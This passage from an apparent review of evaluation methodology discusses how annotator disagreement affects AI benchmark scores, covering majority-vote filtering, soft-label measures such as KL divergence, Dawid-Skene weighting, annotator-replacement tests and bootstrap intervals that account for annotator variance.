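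The two-out-of-three rule applied to complete answers, so two annotators had to agree on the group, on whether it was the meme-maker's own side, and on its role. For a meme about hot oceans, two annotators chose climate activists as the meme-maker's own side, but one called them wise and the other called them winners. The third chose climate deniers as the opposing side and called them fools. No two answers matched completely, so the team dropped the meme, even though all three annotators may have understood it as siding with the activists against the deniers.

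The vote also removed some labels from the memes that stayed. For a meme about Democrats, one annotator labeled them both villain and loser, another only villain, and the third only loser. The recorded answer is "villain" and "loser", although only one annotator chose both. The second annotator had also labeled Republicans as the wise side, but the vote discarded that label.

A model that gives the discarded label loses points. Bollici and colleagues note that most models assign too many groups and roles. About 40% of the roles Gemini-3.6 assigned, averaged over the types of role, were not in the recorded answers. Some of these may be mistakes, and others may be roles that one annotator had also chosen. Checking the extra roles against the three original sets of labels would show how many an annotator had chosen.

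A score on *IRON-Meme* covers only memes that follow a known template, and only readings that two annotators put into the same words. Bollici and colleagues support benchmarks that include people's differing interpretations. Publishing the 298 memes that had no majority label, with their three sets of labels, would serve that aim without changing the main score.

### Models make more mistakes where people disagree

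Removing disputed items usually raises a model's score, because models do worse on them. *What Majority Labels Hide* measured this with 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled its comments as sexist or not sexist, and they disagreed on 34.1%. The study tested GPT-5.6 Terra, which received instructions and a few examples, and two smaller language models trained on the annotators' labels. The models were wrong on 30–45% of the disputed comments and 9–23% of the unanimous ones.

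Suppose a model is wrong on 35% of the contested comments and 15% of the unanimous ones. Its overall error rate is 22%, but a team that dropped the contested comments would report 15% for the same model.

Not all model errors on contested comments are failures. When three annotators split two to one, one picked at random disagrees with the majority label a third of the time, which is close to the models' error rate on these comments.

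GPT-5.6 Terra and the two trained models also made different kinds of errors. GPT-5.6 Terra called too many comments sexist, including 51–59% of those that only one of the three annotators had labelled sexist. The trained models most often made the opposite error, on comments that two annotators had labelled sexist. For a moderator, the first kind of error means removing acceptable comments and the second means leaving sexist ones online. Even so, the scores on the combined test set were close, at 0.799 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.771 for the better of the two trained models, where 1 is perfect.

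Some of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were on comments that all the annotators agreed about. The researchers examined 89 comments that it misclassified as sexist and both trained models classified correctly. Of these, 35 gave women religious advice or advice about modesty, and all three annotators had labelled 23 of the 35 "not sexist". Dropping contested comments would leave these 23 errors in the test.

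The choice of annotators also affects how well each model appears to do. Among the three Moroccan annotators, two labelled 53–54% of comments sexist and the third 35%. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the first two on 83–85% of comments and with the third on 73%, so a panel of three people like the third would have given it a lower score. The trained models agreed about equally with all three, perhaps because they had learned from the labels of all three. As described above, they also had an advantage because the same people labelled the training and test data.

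This study used only text, so its error rates may not carry over to memes or video. The lower scores on the conflicting clips in *EmoMM* are only weak evidence of a similar pattern.

### Two ways to count a disputed item

An early demonstration of this pattern came from ChaosNLI (Nie et al., 2020), a natural language inference dataset with 100 labels per item. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) describes its main result, that models were nearly perfect on items with high agreement and no better than chance on items with low agreement. The 100 labels let the researchers measure how close each split was, which is not possible with three. Researchers have since proposed changing the score itself to reflect the split, and two of these proposals treat disputed items in opposite ways.

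*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimates how consistent annotators are with themselves and uses this to separate each person's stable opinion from noise. It then compares the model's answer with each of those opinions instead of with the majority's label. If Ana, Ben and Carla all hold stable opinions about the rent meme, a model that answers "harmful" agrees with two of the three and gets two thirds of the credit. On a toxic comment task, this method lowered measured performance from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Later work on "jury learning" builds on this by modelling each annotator, so that a user can choose whose judgements a prediction should reflect.

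Kang and Mussmann make mistakes on disputed items cheaper. Their cost for getting an item wrong is

cost = |log((yes votes + 1) ÷ (no votes + 1))|

A mistake on an item with a ten-to-zero vote has a cost of log 11 ≈ 2.40, while a mistake on a six-to-four item has a cost of log(7 ÷ 5) ≈ 0.34. With three annotators, the cost is 1.39 for a unanimous item and 0.41 for a two-to-one item. The new error rate, *normalized excess cost*, is the total cost of the model's mistakes divided by the total cost of getting every item wrong.

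A simple model that detected toxic comments from the words they contained had an ordinary error rate of 5.3% and a normalized excess cost of 1.8%. For a model that looked for injuries in photographs of turkeys, the figures were 6.7% and 4.2%. A more advanced language model had a lower error rate on the toxic comments (4.7%) but the same normalized excess cost (1.8%). Its advantage was apparently in comments on which annotators had disagreed.

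Both methods start from the fact that models tend to make mistakes where people disagree. Gordon and colleagues' method makes models that classify toxic comments look much worse because it measures how often the people affected would disagree with a decision, and some people will disagree with even a good decision on a disputed comment. Kang and Mussmann's method makes these models look better because it measures how bad the mistakes are and assumes that either answer is defensible for an item that divides annotators.

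That assumption suits questions of taste better than questions of fact. In Cecil and Freedman's study of medical chatbots, annotators often split because only one had noticed an error. Missing such an error could harm a patient, but the formula would penalize the mistake only lightly. The formula is also imprecise with only three votes, since replacing one annotator can more than triple an item's penalty or reduce it to less than a third. The next section covers measures that compare a model's answers with the whole spread of human answers.

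### Giving some annotators more weight

A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. Dawid and Skene proposed an alternative in 1979 that estimates each annotator's error rates from the labels alone. For every annotator it builds a table, called a *confusion matrix*, of how often that person gives each label when the true answer is a given category. The method has four steps:

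1. Start with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority votes.
2. Calculate each annotator's error rates by comparing their labels with the guess.
3. Use those error rates to calculate how probable each true label is for each item.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that Ana is right 95% of the time and that Ben and Carla are each right 70% of the time, and "harmful" and "not harmful" are equally common. Ana labels the rent meme "not harmful" and the other two label it "harmful". If the meme is harmful, the chance of these three labels is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245. If it is not, the chance is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0855. The probability that the meme is harmful is therefore 0.0245 ÷ (0.0245 + 0.0855) = 22%, so the weighted method records "not harmful" even though the majority voted "harmful".

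This method depends on three assumptions: every item has one true label, each annotator's error rates are the same for all items, and annotators make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. The second and third fail for the half-hidden weapon. The first may fail for the rent meme, because Ana's label could be a sincere opinion. If she disagrees with the others on most memes, the method will estimate that she is often wrong and give her labels less weight. Filters removed honest dissenters in a similar way in the study by Fleisig and colleagues. Few teams use such methods, and Klie and colleagues found reports of their use for only three text datasets.

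### A test of ranking stability

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same statistical model for a different purpose. Its annotators judge AI systems' answers directly, and it aims to produce a ranking of the systems that changes little when the annotators change.

In STABLEVAL's comparison, Dawid and Skene's method picks the most probable label for each answer. STABLEVAL keeps all the probabilities and awards partial credit, so a single vote can no longer switch an answer from full credit to none. For example, an answer might be correct with probability 0.6, partly correct with probability 0.3 and wrong with probability 0.1. If a partly correct answer is worth half a point, this one earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75 points. A system's score is the average over its answers.

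To test stability, Bonagiri and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets of the annotators and ranked the systems again each time. The table shows how much a system's rank typically varied, where 0 means it never changed.

| What people judged | Systems | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots' answers, by 65 people | 6 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| Abuse in conversations with chatbots, by 8 people | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
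| Accuracy of news summaries, by 169 people | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medical summaries, by 2 experts | 6 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

STABLEVAL was the most stable method on one dataset, tied on two and least stable on one. The ties occurred because each of those datasets has only two systems with clearly different scores. The medical dataset has 39 summaries, too few to estimate the two experts' error rates well. On the chatbots' answers, where only 16.6% of judgements were unanimous, STABLEVAL improved stability, but with all the annotators included, the three methods ranked the six chatbots in the same order.

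An earlier decision about how to count ties affected that ranking more than the choice of method did. The annotators had compared pairs of chatbots and could call a tie, so Bonagiri and colleagues had to decide how much credit a tie earned. When they counted a tie as half a point, GPT-4 led GPT-3.5-turbo 0.847 to 0.840. When they counted it as a win for both, GPT-3.5-turbo led 0.939 to 0.930.

They also simulated annotators, so they knew each system's true quality. With 40% of the annotators working against the task, the mean squared error of the scores was 0.0084 for majority voting, 0.0055 for STABLEVAL and 0.0035 for Dawid and Skene's method. Even then, majority voting ranked the systems with 98.8% accuracy, compared with 99.8% for STABLEVAL. With three labels per item, as in many meme benchmarks, STABLEVAL's scores had a larger error than majority voting's (0.0057 compared with 0.0048),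 although its rankings were slightly more stable.

Bonagiri and colleagues also argue mathematically that STABLEVAL's ranking stops depending on the choice of annotators as the number of items grows. The argument assumes that the statistical model is correct, including that each answer has one true quality level and that annotators make mistakes independently. If tenants and landlords apply different standards to memes like the rent meme, subsets made up mostly of tenants or mostly of landlords will produce different scores however many memes they judge. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that shared biases can break the independence assumption.

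A stable ranking can also be wrong. For example, an alphabetical ranking of the systems would stay the same with any set of annotators. The subsets in this test all came from one pool, so the results cannot show whether people with a different background would rank the systems differently.

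## Scoring models against the spread of human answers

A six-to-four vote and a ten-to-nothing vote produce the same majority label. If benchmark makers keep the vote counts, they can test whether the probability a model gives each category matches the share of annotators who chose it. Classifiers already assign a probability to every category, but accuracy depends only on which is largest. Plank observed in 2022 that most papers proposing ways to learn from annotators' disagreement still tested their models against hard labels, which give each item a single correct answer.

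### Comparing votes with probabilities

Suppose ten people label an image "harmful" or "not harmful", and six choose "harmful". Model A gives "harmful" a probability of 0.60, and model B gives it 0.99. Both models match the majority, so they get the same accuracy score, but four common measures can distinguish them. In the formulas, *p* is the share of votes for a category and *q* is the model's probability for it.

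- *Cross-entropy* is −Σ *p* ln *q*. Each annotator's choice earns the model a penalty that grows as the model's probability for that choice shrinks, and the score is the average penalty.
- *Kullback-Leibler divergence* (KL) is Σ *p* ln(*p* ÷ *q*). It equals the cross-entropy minus the lowest cross-entropy that any model could reach on the item.
- *Jensen-Shannon divergence* takes the midpoint between the votes and the probabilities, then averages the KL divergence of each from that midpoint.
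- *Manhattan distance* is Σ |*p* − *q*|, which runs from 0 to 2.

| Measure (lower is better) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.67 | 1.85 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 1.18 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0 | 0.14 |
| Manhattan distance | 0 | 0.78 |

The first three figures are in nats because they use natural logarithms. For model B, the KL divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.99) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 1.18. It is this high because the model gave a probability of only 0.01 to the answer that four annotators chose.

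Model A matches the votes perfectly and still has a cross-entropy of 0.67, because the annotators disagreed. Cross-entropy scores are therefore not comparable between datasets with different amounts of disagreement. On the same items, cross-entropy ranks models exactly as KL divergence does.

Both measures are sensitive to extreme confidence. If model B raised its 0.99 to 0.999, its KL divergence would rise from 1.18 to 2.09, but its Manhattan distance would only rise from 0.78 to 0.80. A few very confident mistakes can dominate an average. Xu and Jurgens cite work showing that cross-entropy, and to a lesser extent the divergences, can penalise models unfairly and hide differences between them.

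Swapping the votes and the probabilities also changes KL divergence, to 0.46 for model B. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, prefer the usual order because it heavily penalizes a model for ruling out an answer that people chose. Either version reaches its minimum, zero, only when the probabilities equal the vote shares, so they are wrong to say that the swapped version is lowest when a model puts all its probability on the most popular category.

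None of the four measures accounts for the order of a scale. If every annotator rates an image 3 for harm on a scale from 0 to 4, a model certain of 4 and a model certain of 0 both have a Manhattan distance of 2 from the votes. The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far the probability has to move along the scale to match the votes, so it is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second.

### Photographs with fifty labels each

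*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, the best-known image dataset for this kind of scoring. It adds human judgements to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, such as cat, dog and truck. Each of 2,571 crowd workers sorted 200 of the images into these categories. Removing 14 people who failed attention checks left 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per image. The low resolution helped produce disagreement, which is rare for sharp photographs of such things.

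Ordinary networks often agreed with people's first choice but spread the rest of their probability differently. Peterson and colleagues then trained eight kinds of network on either the vote shares or one label per image. Training on vote shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on deliberately unusual ones, such as zebras that counted as horses. It also made the networks' second choices match people's more often.

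That comparison changed two things at once, since fifty new votes per image give a distribution but can also correct a wrong original label. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* collected about six answers per image from 480 annotators for two sets of digits, one handwritten and one generated by a model to be ambiguous. It separated the two effects by training some networks on hard labels from these new votes. The new majority differed from the original label on about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the generated ones.

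The table shows the KL divergence from the new votes for a small image network called LeNet, on images that divided the annotators.

| Labels used for training | Handwritten digits | Generated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 2.21 | 1.61 |
| New majority labels | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Vote shares | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Correcting the labels helped, and using the vote shares brought a large further gain on both sets. On images with unanimous votes, the vote shares and the new majority labels gave almost the same result. The gains in LeNet's accuracy varied with the images. On generated digits with unanimous votes, the corrected labels added 14.8 points and the vote shares another 4.0, while on disputed ones each added 4.4. On the handwritten digits, whose original labels were mostly right, the corrected labels added nothing, and the vote shares added 1.6 points on unanimous images and 2.9 on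 disputed ones.

The choice of answer key also reversed the ranking of two networks. On the disputed generated digits, a network trained on the generator's own labels scored 88% against those labels, while a network trained on people's votes scored 59%. Against the human majority, the first scored 56% and the second 65%. The study used only digits and small networks, and the researchers caution against applying its results to natural photographs.

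Singh and colleagues ran a test with harder photographs. They selected 1,103 images from CIFAR-10H to cover the full range of disagreement, added two text datasets, and trained a small classifier on features from a larger model that they left unchanged.

| Dataset | Votes per item | KL, hard labels | KL, vote shares | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H images | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |
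| Sentence pairs (ChaosNLI) | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Politeness of texts | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |

Singh and colleagues report that KL divergence fell by 32% on average. By their own figures, the fall was 32% only on the image dataset, and 13% and 16% on the two text datasets, so the average is about 20%. Training on vote shares still improved the match to people's answers on all three datasets, but it clearly raised accuracy on only one.

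### Predicting each annotator's answer

A spread of votes can come from people who consistently differ, and a model may do better by predicting each person's answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which four annotators rated how close two questions about aliens were in meaning, on a scale from −5 to 5. They gave −3, −1, 4 and 5, and the average, 1.25, is more than two points from every score.

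In evaluation against individual annotators, the model receives an item and an annotator and predicts that person's label. For the rent meme, the correct predictions are "not harmful" for Ana and "harmful" for Ben and Carla. A model that predicts "harmful" for Ana and Ben and "not harmful" for Carla gets the share of each label right but has an error rate of two thirds. For ratings on a scale, the error is the gap between the predicted and actual ratings, divided by the length of the scale.

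Leonardelli and colleagues ran both kinds of evaluation in the 2025 edition of Learning With Disagreements, the third in a series of open competitions. The first edition, in 2021, combined language and image datasets but drew few entries. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) describes the second, which used only text and only subjective questions, and scored teams on cross-entropy and F1, which balances wrong picks against missed ones. For 2025, the organisers replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance for unordered categories and Wasserstein distance for scales. That edition used four text datasets and drew fifteen teams.

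The largest dataset had about 19,000 short online exchanges in nine languages, and crowd workers judged whether each reply was ironic. The best Manhattan distance was 0.42, compared with 0.52 for a baseline that gave every item the most frequent distribution. Individual workers' labels were harder to predict. The winning team got 28.9% of them wrong, while always guessing the more common label got 31.6% wrong, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline.

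Teams gained much more on two small datasets in which the same four annotators labeled every item. On VariErr's sentence pairs, the best error rate was 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for predicting the most frequent label. But the leading systems used the annotators' written explanations, and an explanation can reveal the label it justifies. Their advantage may shrink on new items without explanations.

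The winning team gave a language model as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt. These examples greatly improved its predictions, whereas the annotator's age, gender and other personal details made almost no difference. Nationality and ethnicity did improve the predictions of some smaller networks. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether a system can predict a new annotator's answers. Xu and Jurgens also note that most studies that score models separately for each group of annotators report the gaps between groups without saying what gap would be fair.

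### Treating the model as one more annotator

A team that wants to use a model as an annotator needs to know whether it does the job as well as the people it would replace. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator, say Ana. For each item, compare how many of the remaining annotators the model matches with how many Ana matches.
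2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana does at least as well as the model.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than Ana's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the cost of human labels and is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

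On the rent meme, a model that answers "harmful" beats Ana, because it matches both Ben and Carla while she matches neither. It ties with Ben and with Carla. A model that answers "not harmful" ties with all three.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, two of them with images. In one, six skilled annotators had scored 500 images of skin lesions for features related to melanoma. Gemini 1.5 Pro won against all six annotators and GPT-4o against none. The models did well on colour and badly on features of shape, such as whether a lesion was symmetrical.

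The test does not reward a model for reproducing disagreement. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for plain categories, a model that always gives the majority's answer does at least as well as every annotator on every item. If annotators split six to four in favor of calling an image harmful, the ideal model under this test answers "harmful" without expressing doubt.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to crowdsourced data, in which different people label different items. The test repeatedly draws a sample of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if alpha reliably stays within a margin, by default 10% of the human disagreement. If the human alpha is 0.50, the margin is 0.05.

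The test covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. For FER+, a set of face images labelled with emotions, alpha was 0.51 among the human annotators and 0.54 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one of them.

CIFAR-10H made it possible to check the test, because its photographs have known categories. The average annotator correctly labeled 94% of the images used. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. So the test worked well where there was a right answer.

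The test is less reliable when people barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only for an alpha of 0.2 or more. Alpha was 0.04 for people's preferences between generated videos and 0.01 for their preferences between generated voices. Another simulation had two groups of annotators with different views. Models that followed the larger group usually passed, while models that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated.

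For teams that want a model to represent differing views, Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group. If the groups weren't recorded, teams can use a stricter version that also fails a model if it raises agreement by more than the margin. This matters because agreement was higher than the people had reached alone in 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt.

### When hard and soft scores favour different models

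A model can be best on one kind of score and worst on the other. Öhman and Koufakou trained the same language model on three versions of the emotion labels for Hemingway's novel. The hard labels marked an emotion as present if any annotator had chosen it. The soft labels used the share of annotators who chose it, and the third version also weighted their choices by the intensity they gave the emotion.

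| Labels used for training | F1, averaged over emotions (higher is better) | Cross-entropy against the soft labels (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.616 | 0.681 |
| Vote shares | 0.589 | 0.577 |
| Vote shares weighted by intensity | 0.607 | 0.548 |

Models trained on hard labels had better F1 but worse cross-entropy than models trained on soft labels, roughly as one would expect. If one annotator in three chose "fear", the hard label is 1 and the soft label is one third, so a model trained on hard labels learns to give high probabilities to emotions that most annotators did not choose.

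The F1 differences are too small to settle which training is better, especially as each result comes from a single run. F1 also depends on the cut-off above which an emotion counts as present. The best cut-off for both soft-label models was 0.10, the lowest the researchers tried, so a lower one might have improved their F1. The cross-entropy gap is wider and remained when the researchers left out the annotator who labelled only 184 passages, although the intensity weighting then no longer helped.

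Vote shares also do not show which emotions each person chose together, so soft scores based on them do not capture this either. Suppose four people label two clips. For the first, two people tick both anger and disgust, and the other two tick neither. For the second, two tick only anger and two tick only disgust. Each emotion gets a 50% share on both clips, so a model that treats each emotion separately can get a perfect soft score on both without distinguishing them.

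Scoring whole sets of labels would solve this. Over the four possible sets (both, neither, only anger, only disgust), the two clips have the maximum possible Manhattan distance. Scoring whole sets is impractical for long label lists, though. Choosing up to three of eight emotions already gives 93 possible sets, and three annotators are far too few to estimate how often each is chosen. Predicting each annotator's set is more realistic, if the team has kept the annotators' separate answers.

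### Estimating a spread from a few votes

Three votes give only a rough estimate of how a large group would divide. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call an image harmful, and a model assigns "harmful" a probability of exactly 0.60. The model's average Manhattan distance from the vote shares of random three-person panels is still well above zero.

| Annotators on the panel | Average distance for a perfect model |
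|---|---|
| 3 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.08 |

The irony dataset had about five annotators per exchange, so a good part of the winning team's 0.42 was probably unavoidable.

Small panels can also make Manhattan distance favour overconfident models. If 80% of possible annotators would say "harmful", a panel of three is unanimous for "harmful" 51% of the time. A model that is certain of "harmful" then has an average distance of 0.400, while one that correctly predicts 0.80 has 0.410. Cross-entropy, by contrast, is lowest for the model that predicts the true share when averaged over many panels of any size. It penalises extreme confidence severely, but it is the safer measure for ranking models when there are few votes per item.

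Chance errors in small panels mostly average out over thousands of items, so a few votes per item can be enough to compare models, even though they are too few to describe any single item well. The digit study found large gains from about six labels per image, but the vote shares it tested the models against also came from panels that small. Kang and Mussmann add one imaginary vote to each side, so a 3–0 vote counts as 80% rather than 100%.

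Collecting more votes does not remove mistakes that many people share. The CIFAR-10H workers had to label tiny pictures quickly, and some of their "dog" votes for a cat are errors, so a model that exactly matches their votes also copies those errors. People have long argued over whether minority votes, such as those on a disputed meme, are noise or information, and using a soft score treats them as information by default.

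### From a spread of answers to a decision

Kang and Mussmann object that soft measures test how well a model matches the spread of people's answers rather than how well it decides. Suppose model C gives the six-to-four image 0.45 for "harmful" and 0.55 for "not harmful". Its Manhattan distance is 0.30, much better than model B's 0.78, but model C picks the minority's answer and model B picks the majority's.

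Their alternative, the normalized excess cost from the previous section, scores only the model's decision and penalizes a mistake less when the vote was close. The cost can also come from a measure other than votes. For high blood pressure, they used a patient's distance from the diagnostic limit of 130, so missing a reading of 180 has a far higher cost than missing one of 132. When the cost comes from votes, the result depends on the formula used to convert them. A model that detected toxic comments had a normalized excess cost of 1.8%, 1.6% or 0.9% under three reasonable formulas applied to the same votes.

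In Kang and Mussmann's experiments, switching between decision scores and probability scores rarely changed which model came out ahead. Rankings by excess cost correlated at about 0.90 with rankings by the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between probabilities and outcomes, and at 0.95 to 0.98 with rankings by plain error rate. The greater danger is assuming that errors matter little whenever the vote is close. Kang and Mussmann warn that some items may look ambiguous because they affect people who are scarce among the annotators, and they advise checking whether the items where errors count least cluster in particular groups.

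A moderator still has to remove the meme or leave it up, which is a reason to publish a final rule alongside the votes. If leaving a harmful meme online is twice as bad as removing a harmless one, the moderator should remove any meme that more than a third of people would call harmful. A meme that 40% would call harmful is then removed, although a majority vote would keep it. Good probabilities, like Model A's, make such a rule easier to apply. If a model reports 0.99 or 0.01 for every meme, lowering the threshold from a half to a third changes no decisions.

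How serious each type of mistake is and whose votes should count are policy choices that the probabilities cannot determine. The spread is also not the right target for every benchmark. Suppose a platform has a written rule that harm requires an attack on a protected group, and the benchmark tests whether models follow that rule. Votes from people who misread the rule are then errors, and a single label from someone who knows it is a better answer key than the spread.

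## Measuring and reporting the uncertainty in labels

Whether a benchmark uses single labels or vote shares, other annotators would have labelled its items somewhat differently, which would have changed every model's score. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) report in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that nearly all existing significance tests and intervals for AI models measure only the variation between items. The interval from the item bootstrap described earlier, for example, doesn't account for variation between annotators.

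### How much the annotators add

Suppose a team wants to know what share of a model's generated images people find harmful. Ana, Ben and Carla each label the same 500 images, and the model's score is the share of their 1,500 labels that say "harmful". Three kinds of variation affect this score:

- *Item variance*: some images look harmful to more people than others do.
- *Annotator variance*: some people say "harmful" more often than others, whatever the image.
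- *Residual variance*: everything else, such as one person's reaction to one particular image, or a slip.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If K annotators each label all N items, the variance of the score is

item variance ÷ N + annotator variance ÷ K + residual variance ÷ (N × K)

and the square root of the result is the standard error. Let the three variances be 0.10, 0.01 and 0.14. They add up to 0.25, which is the variance of a yes-or-no label when half of all labels say "harmful". An annotator variance of 0.01 means that people's personal rates of saying "harmful" typically lie 10 points from the average. The three Moroccan annotators in the study of Arabic comments differed by about that much.

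With 500 images and three annotators, the standard error is √(0.00020 + 0.00333 + 0.00009) = 0.060, or 6.0 points. A bootstrap over images alone leaves out the middle term and gives 1.7 points.

| Design | Labels | Standard error, in points | Standard error if annotators are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 images, the same 3 annotators | 1,500 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 images, the same 3 annotators | 3,000 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
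| 500 images, the same 6 annotators | 3,000 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 500 images, 75 annotators, 3 for each image | 1,500 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Doubling the images hardly helps, because the annotator term alone is 5.8 points however many images the team adds. The narrower calculation still falls from 1.7 to 1.2, so the larger benchmark looks much more precise than the smaller one. Doubling the annotators helps more. The last row needs no extra labels, because it divides the 1,500 labels among 75 people who label 20 images each, so no single person's strictness affects the result much.

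For the first design, the usual 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors extends about 12 points either way. That is too narrow, because three people give only a rough estimate of how much annotators vary. The standard correction for small samples raises the multiplier to nearly 4, so the interval extends more than 20 points either way.

Leaving out the annotator term is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to measure only the judgments of its own annotators. For example, if a platform has three moderators and wants to know how often they would object to a model's images, other moderators' opinions don't matter. Most benchmark papers make a broader claim, such as "22% of this model's images are harmful", so their annotators are a sample, just as their images are.

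A team can estimate the three variances from a table of labels with a row for each image and a column for each annotator. The spread of the column averages gives the annotator variance, and the spread of the row averages gives the item variance, after the team subtracts the residual's contribution from each. If each person labels each image only once, the residual combines stable opinions with momentary errors, and the team can separate the two only by having the same people label the same images again.

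### Comparing two models

Researchers often care more about the gap between two models than about either model's score, and much of the annotator variance can cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. If Carla, a strict annotator, labels the images from both models, her strictness raises both harm rates and leaves the difference unchanged. Variance from the prompts can also cancel if both models get the same ones, since some prompts lead any model to draw something harmful.

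Suppose each model's score has the variances above, and half of the item variance comes from the prompts. If each model gets its own prompts and its own panel of three, the standard error of the gap between two models' scores is 8.5 points. If both models share the prompts and the panel, and each annotator is equally strict with both, it falls to 2.0 points. Sharing does not cancel an annotator's reaction to one model in particular. For example, Ben may mind cartoon violence, and only one of the models may draw cartoons. If such reactions make up a tenth of the annotator variance, the standard error with shared prompts and a shared panel is 3.2 points.

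In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese machine translation systems. Three translators marked each document, so the researchers could simulate smaller studies by sampling the annotations. They then calculated how often a second study agreed with the first on the direction of every difference that was significant in the first. English–German rankings were about twice as stable when one translator judged all the systems' versions of a document as when the simulation assigned versions to translators freely.

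Riley and colleagues also tried correcting for strictness afterwards, by subtracting each annotator's average score and dividing by the spread of that annotator's scores. This made rankings more stable, especially in studies that had divided the work badly among annotators. On a question such as harm, though, the correction treats a person who finds many images harmful as someone who is using the scale wrongly, and so removes some of the difference in standards that a benchmark may be meant to record.

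Cancellation also fails when a model agrees with some annotators more than others, as GPT-5.6 Terra did in the study of Arabic comments. Replacing one annotator in that study would change both the models' scores and the gap between them.

### A bootstrap over items, annotators and responses

The formula works for averages. For majority votes, F1 and most other scores, a team can extend the bootstrap instead:

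1. Draw as many items as the benchmark has, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Draw as many annotators as the benchmark has, again putting each one back. Use the same drawn annotators for every item, so that a strict annotator stays strict throughout. Someone who comes up twice gets two votes.
3. If the model answered each item several times, draw from its stored answers for each item. If annotators labelled items more than once, draw from their repeated labels too.
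4. Apply the benchmark's own rule for turning labels into an answer key, and score every model against the result.
5. Record the scores and the gaps between models.
6. Repeat all this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of each score and each gap.

Step 2 assumes that every annotator labelled every item. Crowd workers usually label in batches, in which case the computer should draw batches first, then items and annotators within each batch.

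Homan and colleagues use a simpler version that draws labels afresh for each item, as if no one had labelled more than one item, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this simplification in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In one of their datasets, DICES, 123 annotators each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers simulated two models. Model A's answers were another random draw of the human labels, and model B's were the same except that 30% were changed at random. Model A is therefore better by construction, and a sound test with enough data should detect the difference.

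Ignoring who labelled what makes the evidence for a gap between models look stronger than it is. With 40 annotators on each of 125 conversations, the p-value for the gap in accuracy was 0.045 when the simulation kept the same annotators across items and 0.019 when it drew labels afresh. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the models were equally good.) With 20% of the answers changed, the gap was not significant at any number of labels up to 50,000 when the simulation kept the same annotators, but it reached significance at 25,000 when the simulation drew labels afresh. In another dataset, crowd workers had judged the toxicity of social media comments in batches of 20. Keeping the batches together raised the number of labels needed for a significant gap in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

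The full bootstrap understates the annotator variance when the panel is small. With three annotators, one resample in nine contains the same person three times, and the variance is a third too low on average. In the first example, the standard error would come out at about 5 points instead of 6. A team with three annotators should treat the result as a lower limit, or recruit more people to label a random sample of the items.

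### More items or more annotators per item

A team that can collect a fixed number of labels has to choose between labeling more items and collecting more labels for each one. In 2020, Card, Henderson and colleagues concluded in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that the most typical design for human rating studies was too small to detect the small differences between models that researchers often study. Later studies on how to divide a fixed number of labels appear to conflict.

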